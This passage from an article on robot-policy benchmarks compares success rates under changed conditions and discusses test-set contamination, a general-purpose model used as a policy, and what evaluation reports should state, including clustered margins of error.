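| Language | Appearance and task | 82.5% | 49.6% |
| Memory | Appearance and task | 52.3% | 20.3% |
| Manipulation | Appearance | 39.9% | 32.1% |

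Manipulation held up best in this table, perhaps because only the appearance changed, but one task skews its average. Picking objects off a turntable makes up a quarter of that average, and the policy scored zero on it under familiar conditions and 32.5 per cent under new ones. Without the turntable task, manipulation success fell from 53.2 to 32.0 per cent, a loss of about 40 per cent of the successes, which is about the same proportion as in the language tasks.

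X Square Robot also tried GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, as a policy. The model received camera images and output gripper positions, which a controller carried out. It succeeded 36.2 per cent of the time under new conditions, slightly more often than the best fine-tuned policy, though the difference is small for a test with ten episodes per environment. It did better than that policy on reasoning tasks (47.0 against 36.4 per cent) and worse on manipulation (25.3 against 32.1 per cent). So broad knowledge from outside robotics can make up for some of what a few hundred demonstrations leave out, particularly when the difficulty is working out what the person wants.

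Both benchmarks rely partly on developers not training for the test. Gao and colleagues have published EBench's test set, so a developer could train on it. X Square Robot can generate new scenes for X2Real, which makes memorising a fixed list useless, but a developer could still train on the same kinds of change. It is also uncertain how well X2Real predicts real performance. X Square Robot compared one policy's success on eight simulated tasks with its success on the real versions and found a correlation of 0.74. This suggests that the simulator gets the difficulty of tasks roughly right, but does not show that it would rank different policies correctly.

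### What an evaluation report should state

Suppose a manufacturer says that its household robot succeeds 85 per cent of the time in new kitchens. A buyer could make much more of this figure if the report also stated the following:

- *Training data:* 50 demonstrations in each of 32 kitchens, with none of the test kitchens or mugs among them.
- *What changed:* the room, the mug and the position of the sink, but not the camera, the arm or the wording.
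- *Size of the change:* sinks up to two metres from the table, compared with one metre in training.
- *Score without the change:* 95 per cent in the training kitchens.
- *Number of trials:* ten runs in each of eight new kitchens, with separate results for each kitchen.

Evaluators have to state how much the test differs from the training data for each kind of change, since a policy may have seen hundreds of mugs but only one camera angle. The comparison should cover all the data used to train the policy, including any previous training. A company that doesn't know what was in that data should say so, because it can't claim that the test conditions were new.

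It is more useful to give the size of a change in physical units than to label it "hard". LIBERO-Plus sorts its tasks into five levels of difficulty by how many of four reference policies solved them, so the hardest level contains the tasks that none of the four solved. These levels help in comparing policies, but a robot's owner can't use them to work out how far the camera can move before the robot starts to fail. The levels would also change with a different set of reference policies.

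Comparison with the score in the unchanged setting shows how much performance a policy loses in a new one. A policy that scores 35 per cent in new kitchens may have scored 95 per cent in the unchanged setting, or it may never have been able to do the task. These two problems need different remedies.

Runs in the same kitchen tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of trials can overstate the evidence behind a score. In the pouring task of Lin and colleagues, the policy succeeded in 85 per cent of 40 runs. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, but they took place in only eight environments, and the success rate varied between them with a standard deviation of 19.4 points. Treating each environment as one observation gives a margin of about 16 points, so the average success rate across all such environments could plausibly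 be as low as 69 per cent. Extra runs would narrow that range more if they took place in new kitchens than in the same eight.
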